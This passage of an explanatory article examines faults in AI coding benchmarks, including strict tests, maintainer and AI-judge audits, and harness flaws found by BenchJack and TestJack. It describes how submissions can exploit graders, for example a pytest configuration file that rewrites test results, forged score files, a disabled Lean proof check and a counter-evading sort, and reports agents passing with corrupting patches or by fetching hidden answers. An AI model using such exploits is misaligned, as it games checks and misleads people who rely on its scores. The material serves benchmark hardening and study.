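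The engineers also rejected many of the flags, most often those claiming that an instruction gave away the solution. AI auditors may therefore exaggerate this fault, which is a reason to be cautious about the independent reviewer's complaint that requirements sections reveal too much.

On the revised set, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four tasks, or 99.4%. Faulty tasks may have caused most of the best models' failures on the original set, but the repair method also favored a high score. Opus 5 was one of the two models whose failures the researchers used to find faults, so they were more likely to repair or discard a task it had failed. Added instructions can make a task easier as well as fairer. Dan and colleagues also warn that models may have memorized the original fixes, which were public before the models were trained.

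### How often strict tests reject correct patches

Paying engineers to review every new benchmark is expensive. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect overly strict tests automatically. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests of each task, but not the gold patch or the repository. Each model had to imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the description but not the tests, and then judge whether every correct patch by these developers would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models answered no.

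In one flagged task, a Django date-selection form crashes when a request contains a very large year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test requires the form to return the exact string `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values instead, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the two models on tasks they had not used to develop their prompt. Together, the models flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict (89%) and 4 of the 94 tasks known to be fine (4%). The fine tasks were easy, each solved by at least 90% of the leading agents, so the false alarm rate could be higher on hard tasks. On the whole benchmarks, the method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

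The top 30 agents on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. This gap could arise because the tests rejected correct patches or because the judges flagged difficult tasks. To investigate, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed. 61% of them passed. When the model loosened tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Loosening a test can let wrong patches pass, so some of the 61% are probably wrong.

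If all of them were correct, each agent's score would rise by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. SWE-ABS's stricter tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents on the same benchmark by 14.6 points on average. Verified appears to have many tests that are too strict and many that are too weak, so an agent's total score could be roughly right even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

### How models pass broken tasks

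In the eight months before OpenAI's July audit, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents judged 200 of these tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. A model that passed none of the broken tasks could have scored at most 72.6% by the agents' count, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents judged broken, and at least 105 of the tasks that the engineers judged broken.

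The high scores on Verified raise the same question. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press responded to OpenAI's first audit by writing that Verified was now saturated, with a top score of 93.9%, but that models below that level could still improve. A reader asked how any model could score so high if so many tests rejected correct work. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could have reached only 83.6%, so the top model must have passed at least 51 of them.

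A broken task is not necessarily an impossible one. The table sets out how each of OpenAI's four types of fault affects a submission.

| Fault | Correct patches that fail | How a patch can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Those that differ from the gold patch in a detail the tests check | By using the same name, wording or format |
| Underspecified prompt | Those that do only what the prompt asks | By adding the unstated behavior |
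| Low-coverage tests | None because of this fault | By doing only the part that the tests check |
| Misleading prompt | Those that follow the prompt | By departing from the prompt |

Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, but too few tasks have them to account for the score. OpenAI's agents put about 30 tasks in this category and its engineers about 69, which leaves 170 and 180 tasks, respectively, with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. A model that failed all of those remaining tasks could have scored at most 76.7% by the agents' count or 75.4% by the engineers'. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed at least 26 of them by the agents' count and at least 36 by the engineers'.

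Many such passes may be legitimate, because an agent that follows the project's conventions will often choose the same format as the original developer. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged four tasks that human reviewers had called fine. Each required a particular choice that the description left open, such as a fixed order for a list, and nearly all the leading agents made that choice anyway. An agent working on the SymPy task might likewise notice that the function also fails when *p* is not prime, and fix that.

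An agent that doesn't know the original fix is less likely to pass when the tests require a more arbitrary detail. A careful programmer might well choose the name `get_annotation`, but would be very unlikely to guess the full text of scikit-learn's deprecation warning. An agent that produces that text has probably remembered the original fix or looked it up. A pass on the flipt task is harder to interpret, because the agent could also have made the same mistake as Flipt's developers.

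## Test verdicts compared with those of maintainers and other judges

Reading a task can reveal that its tests might reject a good patch, but measuring how often they do requires a second judge to grade the same submissions without relying on the tests. Two organizations tried this in 2026. METR used human maintainers and found that SWE-bench Verified's tests accept many patches that maintainers would reject, but rarely reject one that maintainers would accept. Datacurve used an AI judge on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the tests' wrong rejections were almost three times as common as their wrong acceptances.

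### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published its study in March 2026. METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

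The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written gold patches, which the projects had merged (accepted into their main code) years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, though they could have guessed from its style or recognized an old fix. METR helped the agents by deleting debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

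The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR took this as a measure of how strict or erratic the reviewing was, and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. This is the usual correction for grading errors, assuming the maintainers have a false-fail rate of 32% and a false-pass rate of zero.

The models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted maintainer scores and 34.9 points above their unadjusted ones. Those gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and 23% from the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten of the patches that had passed the tests. The technology site LeadDev reports that this share ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model. After adjustment, the overall share is about four in ten,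 which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary.

The adjustment is based on 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error margins, and it treated the patches as independent even though the models worked on the same 95 issues. Reviewers may also differ in how strict they are. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so there is no way to tell whether the larger gap comes from weak tests or a strict reviewer.

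The maintainers also rated each patch's progress toward being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches got at least 80%. When METR counted every patch rated that high as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about final details does not explain the whole gap.

### Wrong function, broken neighbors and poor style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not resolve the issue or contained bugs. Others resolved it but broke something else in the project. The rest worked but had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Patches in this last group are not false passes, because they do the task, so neither of METR's gaps is a false-pass rate.

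The reasons differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without doing what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 produced only slightly more acceptable patches, but on many issues where its predecessor had failed the tests, it passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

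METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

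METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their patches after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

In a smaller 2025 comparison, METR's own staff reviewed test-passing patches by a single model on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample. METR warns against comparing the two sets of results directly.

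### Is a mergeable patch the same as a correct one?

Verbose code should matter more to a manager estimating how much review an agent's work will need than to a researcher testing whether the agent can fix a bug, especially if the issue said nothing about style. The maintainers rejected about 15 patches that were already part of their own projects, so their decisions involve a good deal of personal judgment.

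A merged patch may still not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents wrote and real projects merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement that the study required, but nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was not evidence that the fix had any effect.

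Real merges can also happen with very little review. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), projects accepted 57% of agents' performance changes and 65% of humans'. The median time to merge was 0.03 hours (under two minutes) for agents' changes and 2.65 hours for humans'. METR's maintainers almost certainly reviewed changes more strictly than these projects did.

Some benchmark makers now grade code quality as well as correctness. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) combines tests of whether the code works with measures of how well it follows the existing codebase's practices. This is closer to what a maintainer wants, but readers can't tell from a combined score whether an agent writes broken code or merely untidy code.

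### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, published its audit in May 2026 alongside its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. That would make 900 trials per benchmark, but Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) says 789 were analyzed for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE. For every trial, a language model read the patch and the full record of the agent's work, then decided whether the code did the task.

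| Benchmark | Tests accepted, judge rejected | Tests rejected, judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

On its website, Datacurve gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 8% and 25%.

One wrong rejection had the same cause as those on pylint-4551. The hidden tests referred to a private helper function, `parseRpmQfLine`, that the task description never mentioned, so they failed an agent's patch that did the same work without that function.

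Some of the wrong acceptances may be copied fixes rather than false passes. Noqta reports that in 33 of 38 improper passes on SWE-Bench Pro, the agent retrieved the original fix from the repository's history.

The 24% and 8.5% are more likely shares of all trials than shares of correct and wrong patches respectively, as VentureBeat, among others, presented them. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026) words the rates as VentureBeat does, but also gives the overall disagreement between tests and judge as 33% on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.4% on DeepSWE. If the two rates had separate denominators, the overall figure would be a weighted average of them and could not exceed 24%. It would equal their sum, about 33%, only if both were shares of all trials. A commentator could have produced the 33% by adding the two rates, which would make this argument circular, but Noqta attributes a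 similar total, about a third of trials, to Datacurve itself.

The difference matters for anyone who wants the false-fail rate, which is a share of correct submissions only. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 trials on SWE-Bench Pro passed the tests. Datacurve's percentages would then give these counts:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: pass | 465 | 85 | 550 |
| Tests: fail | 240 | 210 | 450 |
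| Total | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

The false-fail rate would be 34% (240 of 705) and the false-pass rate would be 29% (85 of 295), both well above the published percentages.

### How far to trust the AI judge

An AI judge can accept a correct solution that no test author foresaw. It can also miss a bug, and if the tests had failed that patch, an audit like Datacurve's wrongly counts the failure as a test error. Datacurve's judge also read the agent's full record, which may include confident explanations of why the patch is right.

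*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* notes that nobody has independently calibrated the judge, though Datacurve released its labels and trajectories so that others could. According to the notes to James Shi's talk *DeepSWE* (2026), Datacurve describes its results in a later technical report as disagreement between the tests and the judge. That description is more accurate than "error rate".

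One way to calibrate a judge is to check whether it finds the problems that human reviewers find. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) converts human reviewers' comments on real code changes into tests. An AI reviewer comments on the same change, a coding agent revises the code based on those comments, and the tests show whether the revision fixed the problem the human raised. Running Datacurve's judge on the patches that METR's maintainers reviewed would be a more direct check, as long as rejections for style were separated from rejections for bugs.

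OpenAI's reviewers later judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken, which supports the direction of Datacurve's finding. But if wrong rejections came only from broken tasks, four in five trials on those tasks would have to be correct patches that failed for the overall rate to reach 24%. That seems high, because the best models pass many broken tasks. The 789 trials also came from only 30 tasks, so if the errors were concentrated in the broken ones, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction.

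### Checks on DeepSWE

Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was introducing a rival to the benchmark it criticized. It had authors write DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, with tests that check what the program does, not how its code is organized. Before finalizing a task, it ran agents on it, used a language model to flag cases that the tests might misjudge, and had a person fix them. A similar model should find few errors after that, so the 1.1% error rate partly results from how Datacurve built the benchmark. The tests may still be good, but someone else needs to confirm their low error rate.

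Within days of DeepSWE's release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each reference solution against its own tests. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked software that the harness needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when rerun alone. Kim could not determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some software had changed since the release. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so Datacurve's audit could have overlooked them.

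In June Datacurve released a revision, described in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). The revision removed unreliable tests and fixed problems caused by changes in outside software, which may explain some of Kim's four failures. It also began grading patches in a separate environment from the one where the agent works. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Datacurve changed the agents' working environment at the same time, so the rise does not measure how many correct patches the old version rejected.

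Wider use of DeepSWE has not provided the missing check on its tests. Epoch AI lists the benchmark but copies the scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. Anthropic ran it independently and reported 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to LLM Reference, but it used the same tests, so its score can't be used to judge whether those tests are right.

### Why the false-fail figures differ so much

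Estimates of how often these benchmarks grade good work unfairly range from about 4% to 61%. The highest comes from OpenAI's 2024 screening of the original SWE-bench, which *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites as a warning about tests that do not match their instructions. The table shows what each figure measures.

| Judge | Benchmark | What was counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainers | Verified | Issues where they would accept a failed patch | 27 issues with failed patches | 3.7% |
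| Epoch AI | Verified | Faulty tasks of any kind | All 500 tasks | 5–10% |
| Datacurve's AI judge | SWE-Bench Pro | Failed patches judged correct | Probably all trials | 24% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Verified | Tasks with a serious fault of any kind | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| OpenAI's developers, 2024 | Original SWE-bench | Tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions | 1,699 random tasks | 61.1% |

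Three of the five figures count tasks. Many correct patches still pass on faulty tasks, so the share of faulty tasks can be much higher than the share of correct patches that fail.

METR and Datacurve both looked at individual patches, but their results disagree more when the figures use comparable denominators. METR's 3.7% is a share of issues with failed patches. In the example of 1,000 trials, 240 of the 450 failed patches were correct, or 53%. Even if the published 24% were a share of correct patches, about 37% of the failed patches would be correct.

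Part of the difference probably arises because the benchmarks' makers screened their tests differently. The judges also applied different standards. Datacurve's judge assessed whether the code did the task, while METR's maintainers considered whether they would merge it. The maintainers rejected a third of the human patches, so they would probably also have rejected some working patches that the tests wrongly failed.

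METR's sample was also tiny. METR took 31 failed patches from a pilot and a later check, and did not choose them at random. One acceptable case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and with OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks in Verified are faulty. If a third of the 27 issues had faulty tests, half the failed patches on those issues did the task, and the maintainers accepted 68% of such patches, we would expect about three acceptable cases, but we would see one or none about 17% of the time.

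This uncertainty affects METR's main result, because METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If they would have accepted 19% of those patches, the adjusted gap between test scores and maintainer scores would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

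## Test harnesses that a submission can alter

Stricter tests and clearer instructions don't help if a submission can change how the harness runs the tests or what result it records. Several research groups have attacked benchmarks to find out whether a submission can do this.

### The trust boundary in SWE-bench

In computer security, a trust boundary separates the parts of a system that its operator controls from the parts that someone else may have altered. The operator's software should check anything that crosses this boundary before relying on it. In a coding benchmark, the boundary should lie between the submission and the grader. If both run in the same environment, the submission's code can change the files, programs or printed output that determine the grade, and the harness may then accept a result that the submission wrote.

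SWE-bench applies each patch and runs the tests in the same container, a kind of sandbox. Before the tests run, the harness restores the test files that the original developer edited, which defeats an agent that rewrites the asserts, like the one in the leap-year example. However, the harness leaves in place any files that the patch adds. After the tests run, it reads the results from the printed output. The testing tool pytest automatically loads one kind of configuration file wherever it finds one in a project. Developers use such files to prepare test data, for example, but the files can also change how pytest reports its results.

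In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a nine-line file of this kind that they wrote by hand. A patch containing only that file fixes nothing, yet it passes almost every task in SWE-bench, because the file changes the reported result of any test pytest runs.

### BenchJack's attacks on ten benchmarks

The researchers, all at the University of California, Berkeley, then automated the search for such flaws with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where its grader uses data from a submission. It then searches the code for known kinds of flaws. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaws, and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible.

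An exploit had to run the benchmark in the official way, without altering it beforehand, and could use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. A model under test could therefore have used the same exploit, though BenchJack had the advantage of studying the grader's code first.

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The nine include SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several unrelated kinds of tasks, the exploit passed all the database tasks but less than 90% of the whole benchmark.

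The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or an entire benchmark, and one flaw that affects an entire benchmark is enough for a near-perfect score.

The same group had published results for eight benchmarks in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the group's exploits scored at or near 100% on six of them. All five researchers named in the article also co-wrote the BenchJack paper, so the April results are an earlier stage of the same project and do not independently confirm the paper's findings.

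A different team, Zhu, Jin and colleagues, provided better confirmation in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which examined SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent couldn't read them without the password, but it could replace them and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

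### Flaws that matter for code

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The table gives examples of the four most relevant to code benchmarks. The KernelBench example comes from Zhu and colleagues, and the others come from Wang and colleagues.

| Flaw | Example | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | SWE-bench runs the patch and the tests in one container. | Run the grader outside the agent's environment. |
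| Answers within reach | KernelBench left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. | Remove reference answers from everything the agent can access. |
| Trusted output | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file that the agent can write in advance. | Take the score directly from a protected grader. |
| Gaps in scoring logic | MLE-bench converts an error during scoring into a missing score, which it does not treat as a failure. | Count errors and missing scores as failures. |

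These flaws often combine, so counts of flaws by class are approximate. In SWE-bench, for example, the shared environment lets a patch alter the test results, and the harness then accepts the altered output.

A flawed grader can also pass an agent that does not tamper with anything. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. For these tasks, the grader checks that the booking data stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed all of them. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

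The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, developed to catch such problems, separates two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive result shows that the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

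Some of these flaws were ordinary gaps in testing. KernelBench, which asks for programs that run on graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random test inputs but not their shapes or layout in memory. This raised the measured share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Other flaws lowered scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

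Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of its checks counted an attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in a database log, even if the database had never executed it. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

The Berkeley group's checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions. One simple check is to run an agent that gives only empty responses. If it earns points on any task, the scoring logic has a gap.

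### Patching a harness or moving the grader

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit that had worked on it. The original exploits then almost never worked. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of tasks it could pass without solving them fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Blocking one file or command leaves many other ways to affect a grader that runs alongside the submission.

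The four benchmarks were AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Wang and colleagues credit the original designs, which they say had stronger isolation and more predictable scoring. But the comparison is not a clean test of the benefits of isolation. The researchers chose these benchmarks for further repair because the first patches had worked well, and they list a shared environment as one of SWE-Bench Pro's main flaws.

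*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested isolation more directly by moving each task's grader into a separate sandbox and copying in only the files it needed from the agent's environment. A model then attacked and repaired the grader for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at each stage.

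| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate sandbox | Separate sandbox, then repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack guided by published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

With repairs alone, attacks guided by published exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% when the researchers also used the separate sandbox. This is strong evidence that the design has to include isolation. Even with both measures, an attacker who could read the grader's code usually succeeded.

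A sandbox still has to receive the submission, which can include altered tests. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the new sandbox at first received a copy of the whole project folder, including tests that the agent could have altered. The repair let through only the file that needed fixing and added tests that the agent could not edit. The attacking model then found several other weaknesses, each of which needed another repair.

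Repairs can also make a benchmark reject honest work. When Zeng and colleagues removed the steps that checked whether legitimate solutions still passed, the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2%. The falling rate of successful attacks in the BenchJack repair results therefore does not show that the repaired benchmarks still accept good solutions.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) used 419 exploit attempts from agents' runs to estimate which exploits different kinds of isolation would have prevented. For each of four kinds of flaw (exposed secrets, altered graders, smuggled files and forged scores), running the grader in a separate environment would have blocked the route used in 82% to 95% of the affected task packages. It would not have helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass or check the wrong thing. Two of the researchers also worked on BenchJack, so this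 study is not fully independent of it.

Grading in a separate environment cannot rule out false passes if the submission can change the proof checker's settings. One Terminal-Bench 3 task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. The grader rebuilt the submitted project from scratch in its own environment, but the agent's source file contained a setting that turned off the final check, and an invalid proof received full marks.

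This separation is easier to plan before writing the tasks, because someone must decide which files in each task count as the answer and which belong to the grader. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the scoring instructions enter the container only after the agent has finished. The harness stops any programs the agent left running, takes the grade from the grader's own output and records signs of tampering. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes similar protections as technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks.

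### False passes that isolation cannot prevent

Even a perfectly isolated harness will accept a wrong patch if the tests check too little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for such patches among 4,487 submissions that had passed five recent coding benchmarks. The group again includes some of the people who wrote BenchJack.

In one DeepSWE task, a test compared the sizes of two compressed snapshots and required one to be smaller. A patch by Gemini 3.1 Pro cut off the end of the compressed data to meet this condition, which corrupted the file. The patch passed because the test never decompressed the result.

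In another example, a SWE-Bench Pro task for Open Library required a function to move readers' notes between book records, keep any notes that conflicted, and report the number of conflicts. The only relevant test contained one conflict. A patch by GPT-5.6-Sol canceled the whole move whenever it met a conflict and always reported 1 conflict. The harness restores its test file before grading, so editing that file would have gained nothing. Yao and colleagues do not say whether the model meant to exploit the test.

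The TestJack system has an AI agent compare each passing submission with the task's instructions and write tests for requirements that the submission may have missed. TestJack keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second agent then checks whether the instructions require the tested behavior. A submission counts as refuted if it fails a test that meets both conditions.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Share refuted | Score before | Score after |
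|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench, 13 tasks | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon, 2 tasks | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted submissions. Without it, the share refuted would be 18.6%. TestJack examined only submissions that had passed, so the "after" column removes suspected false passes but leaves every false fail in place.

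TestJack's refutations cover about 20% of all the DeepSWE trials in its study. This conflicts sharply with Datacurve's own audit, in which an AI judge found wrong acceptances in 0.3% of trials. TestJack backs each verdict with a test that anyone can run, which is better evidence than a judge's opinion alone. But an AI still decides whether the instructions require the tested behavior, and those instructions are often unclear. Yao and colleagues found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had at least one requirement that the prompt never stated and most models skipped.

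Yao and colleagues also used a method that audits only a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks it refuted 1,863 submissions, but the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of those. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts, but it is another reason for caution. The examples leave little doubt that DeepSWE has false passes, but the true number could be well below 1,240.

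### Does a working exploit cast doubt on published scores?

The fact that a benchmark can be exploited does not show that anyone has exploited it. BenchJack was built to cheat, while most models under test are asked to solve the task. An ordinary wrong patch to a SWE-bench project does not contain a file that rewrites the test results, so the tests can still reject it.

The attacks show that the false-pass rate *p* can approach 1 if every submission is built to fool the harness, but not how often models produce such submissions. TestJack and the earlier re-grading studies give better evidence about *p* in normal use because they examine patches from ordinary attempts.

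Finding an exploit is also harder for a model that cannot see the grader's code. Zeng and colleagues asked three models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 terminal tasks without access to that code, and at least one attack worked on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models found exploits for 47 of the 89 tasks, while BenchJack, which studied the grader first, could pass nearly all the tasks in its Terminal-Bench audit. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

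Still, these models were told to cheat. Some agents have cheated without being told to, for example by looking up the original fix, but only logs of their runs can show how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to work out which records belonged to the same customer. One agent did so from the data provided and another downloaded the hidden answers, and both got full marks.

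A transcript of the agent's actions may be enough to tell such runs apart. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model records of attacks and honest attempts on terminal tasks. The model rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest attempt about 97% of the time. This fell to 92% when the records left out the agents' written reasoning.

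Zheng and colleagues chose harder cases, in which it was impossible to tell from the task files alone whether an agent had used an exploit. A language model that read only the transcripts was right 36% of the time. Their system also had records of which files reached the grader and where the score came from. The system was right in 96% of the cases it decided, but it gave no verdict in 18 of 144. Benchmark operators who want to rule out tampering therefore need to keep records of the grading process as well as the agent's transcript.

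## Timers, counters and other measures taken while code runs

If two programs return the same sorted list, a test that only compares outputs gives both full marks, even if one takes a second and the other an hour. Some benchmarks therefore also grade programs on instrumented measures, which are scores based on what the harness records during the run, such as elapsed time or the number of database queries.

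| Measure | How the harness records it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Reads a clock before and after the run | How long a user waits |
| Instructions | Reads a counter built into the processor | How much work the processor does |
| Calls or queries | Adds one whenever a call passes through a wrapper or appears in a log | The load on another program, such as a database |
| Peak memory | Reads the largest amount of memory reserved at once | Whether the program fits on the machine |
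| Lines covered | Marks each line of the program that the tests run | How thoroughly the tests exercise the program |

Any of these figures can improve while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

### A sort that scores zero

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list with as few comparisons as possible. This is a sensible goal when comparisons are expensive, for example if a person has to judge which of two photographs is better. The grader puts each number inside an object whose less-than operator adds one to a counter:

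```python
class Counted:
    comparisons = 0

    def __init__(self, value):
        self.value = value

    def __lt__(self, other):
        Counted.comparisons += 1
        return self.value < other.value
```

Python runs `__lt__` whenever a program evaluates `a < b` for two such objects. For the list 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort moves each item left past the larger ones and makes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 comparisons. Merge sort orders each half with one comparison and merges the halves with two more, so it scores 4. Another submission has only one line in its body:

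```python
def sort_items(items):
    return sorted(items, key=lambda item: item.value)
```

The `key` argument makes Python copy the number out of each object and sort the objects by those copies. The output is correct, but comparing plain numbers does not call the `Counted` operator. The counter stays at zero and the submission ranks first, although sorting four items takes at least three comparisons. A programmer could write this line innocently, because `key` is the usual way to sort objects in Python.

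The grader could reject any score below the possible minimum, but a submission could get around this by adding a few pointless comparisons between the objects. Renaming `value` would not help, because a Python program can list an object's attributes. A better repair is to keep the numbers in a separate process and give the submission objects that contain only random labels. To compare two objects, the submission sends their labels to the grader, which adds one to the counter and returns the result. The submission can then learn the order only through counted comparisons.

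This repair makes each comparison much slower, so the grader has to use shorter lists and cannot get a useful running time from the same run. It also rules out methods that sort without comparisons, such as counting how often each value occurs. If the aim is to sort ordinary numbers quickly, those methods are legitimate, and the harness should measure running time instead.

### Clocks, instruction counts and simulated processors

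Users care about wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, but it varies between runs because other jobs may slow the machine and processors change speed as they heat up. A harness therefore has to repeat each measurement, and even then a small difference between two programs may be noise.

Instruction counts vary much less than running times. EvalPerf, an efficiency benchmark from the makers of EvalPlus, relies on counters in the processor. Its setup instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, include a step for enabling access to them in Linux. But a quick addition and a slow read from main memory each count as one instruction, so a program that executes fewer instructions can take longer. Splitting the work among several processor cores can also shorten the running time without reducing the count.

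PIE, a dataset of C++ programs paired with faster versions, times programs with a processor simulator called gem5. A simulator gives the same program the same time on every run and can include memory delays. But simulation is far slower than running the program directly, and the result applies to the simulated processor, which may differ from the user's.

### How KernelBench times GPU code

Much of the documented cheating on speed benchmarks involves GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. These chips do most of the computation in AI, so faster kernels save money and electricity.

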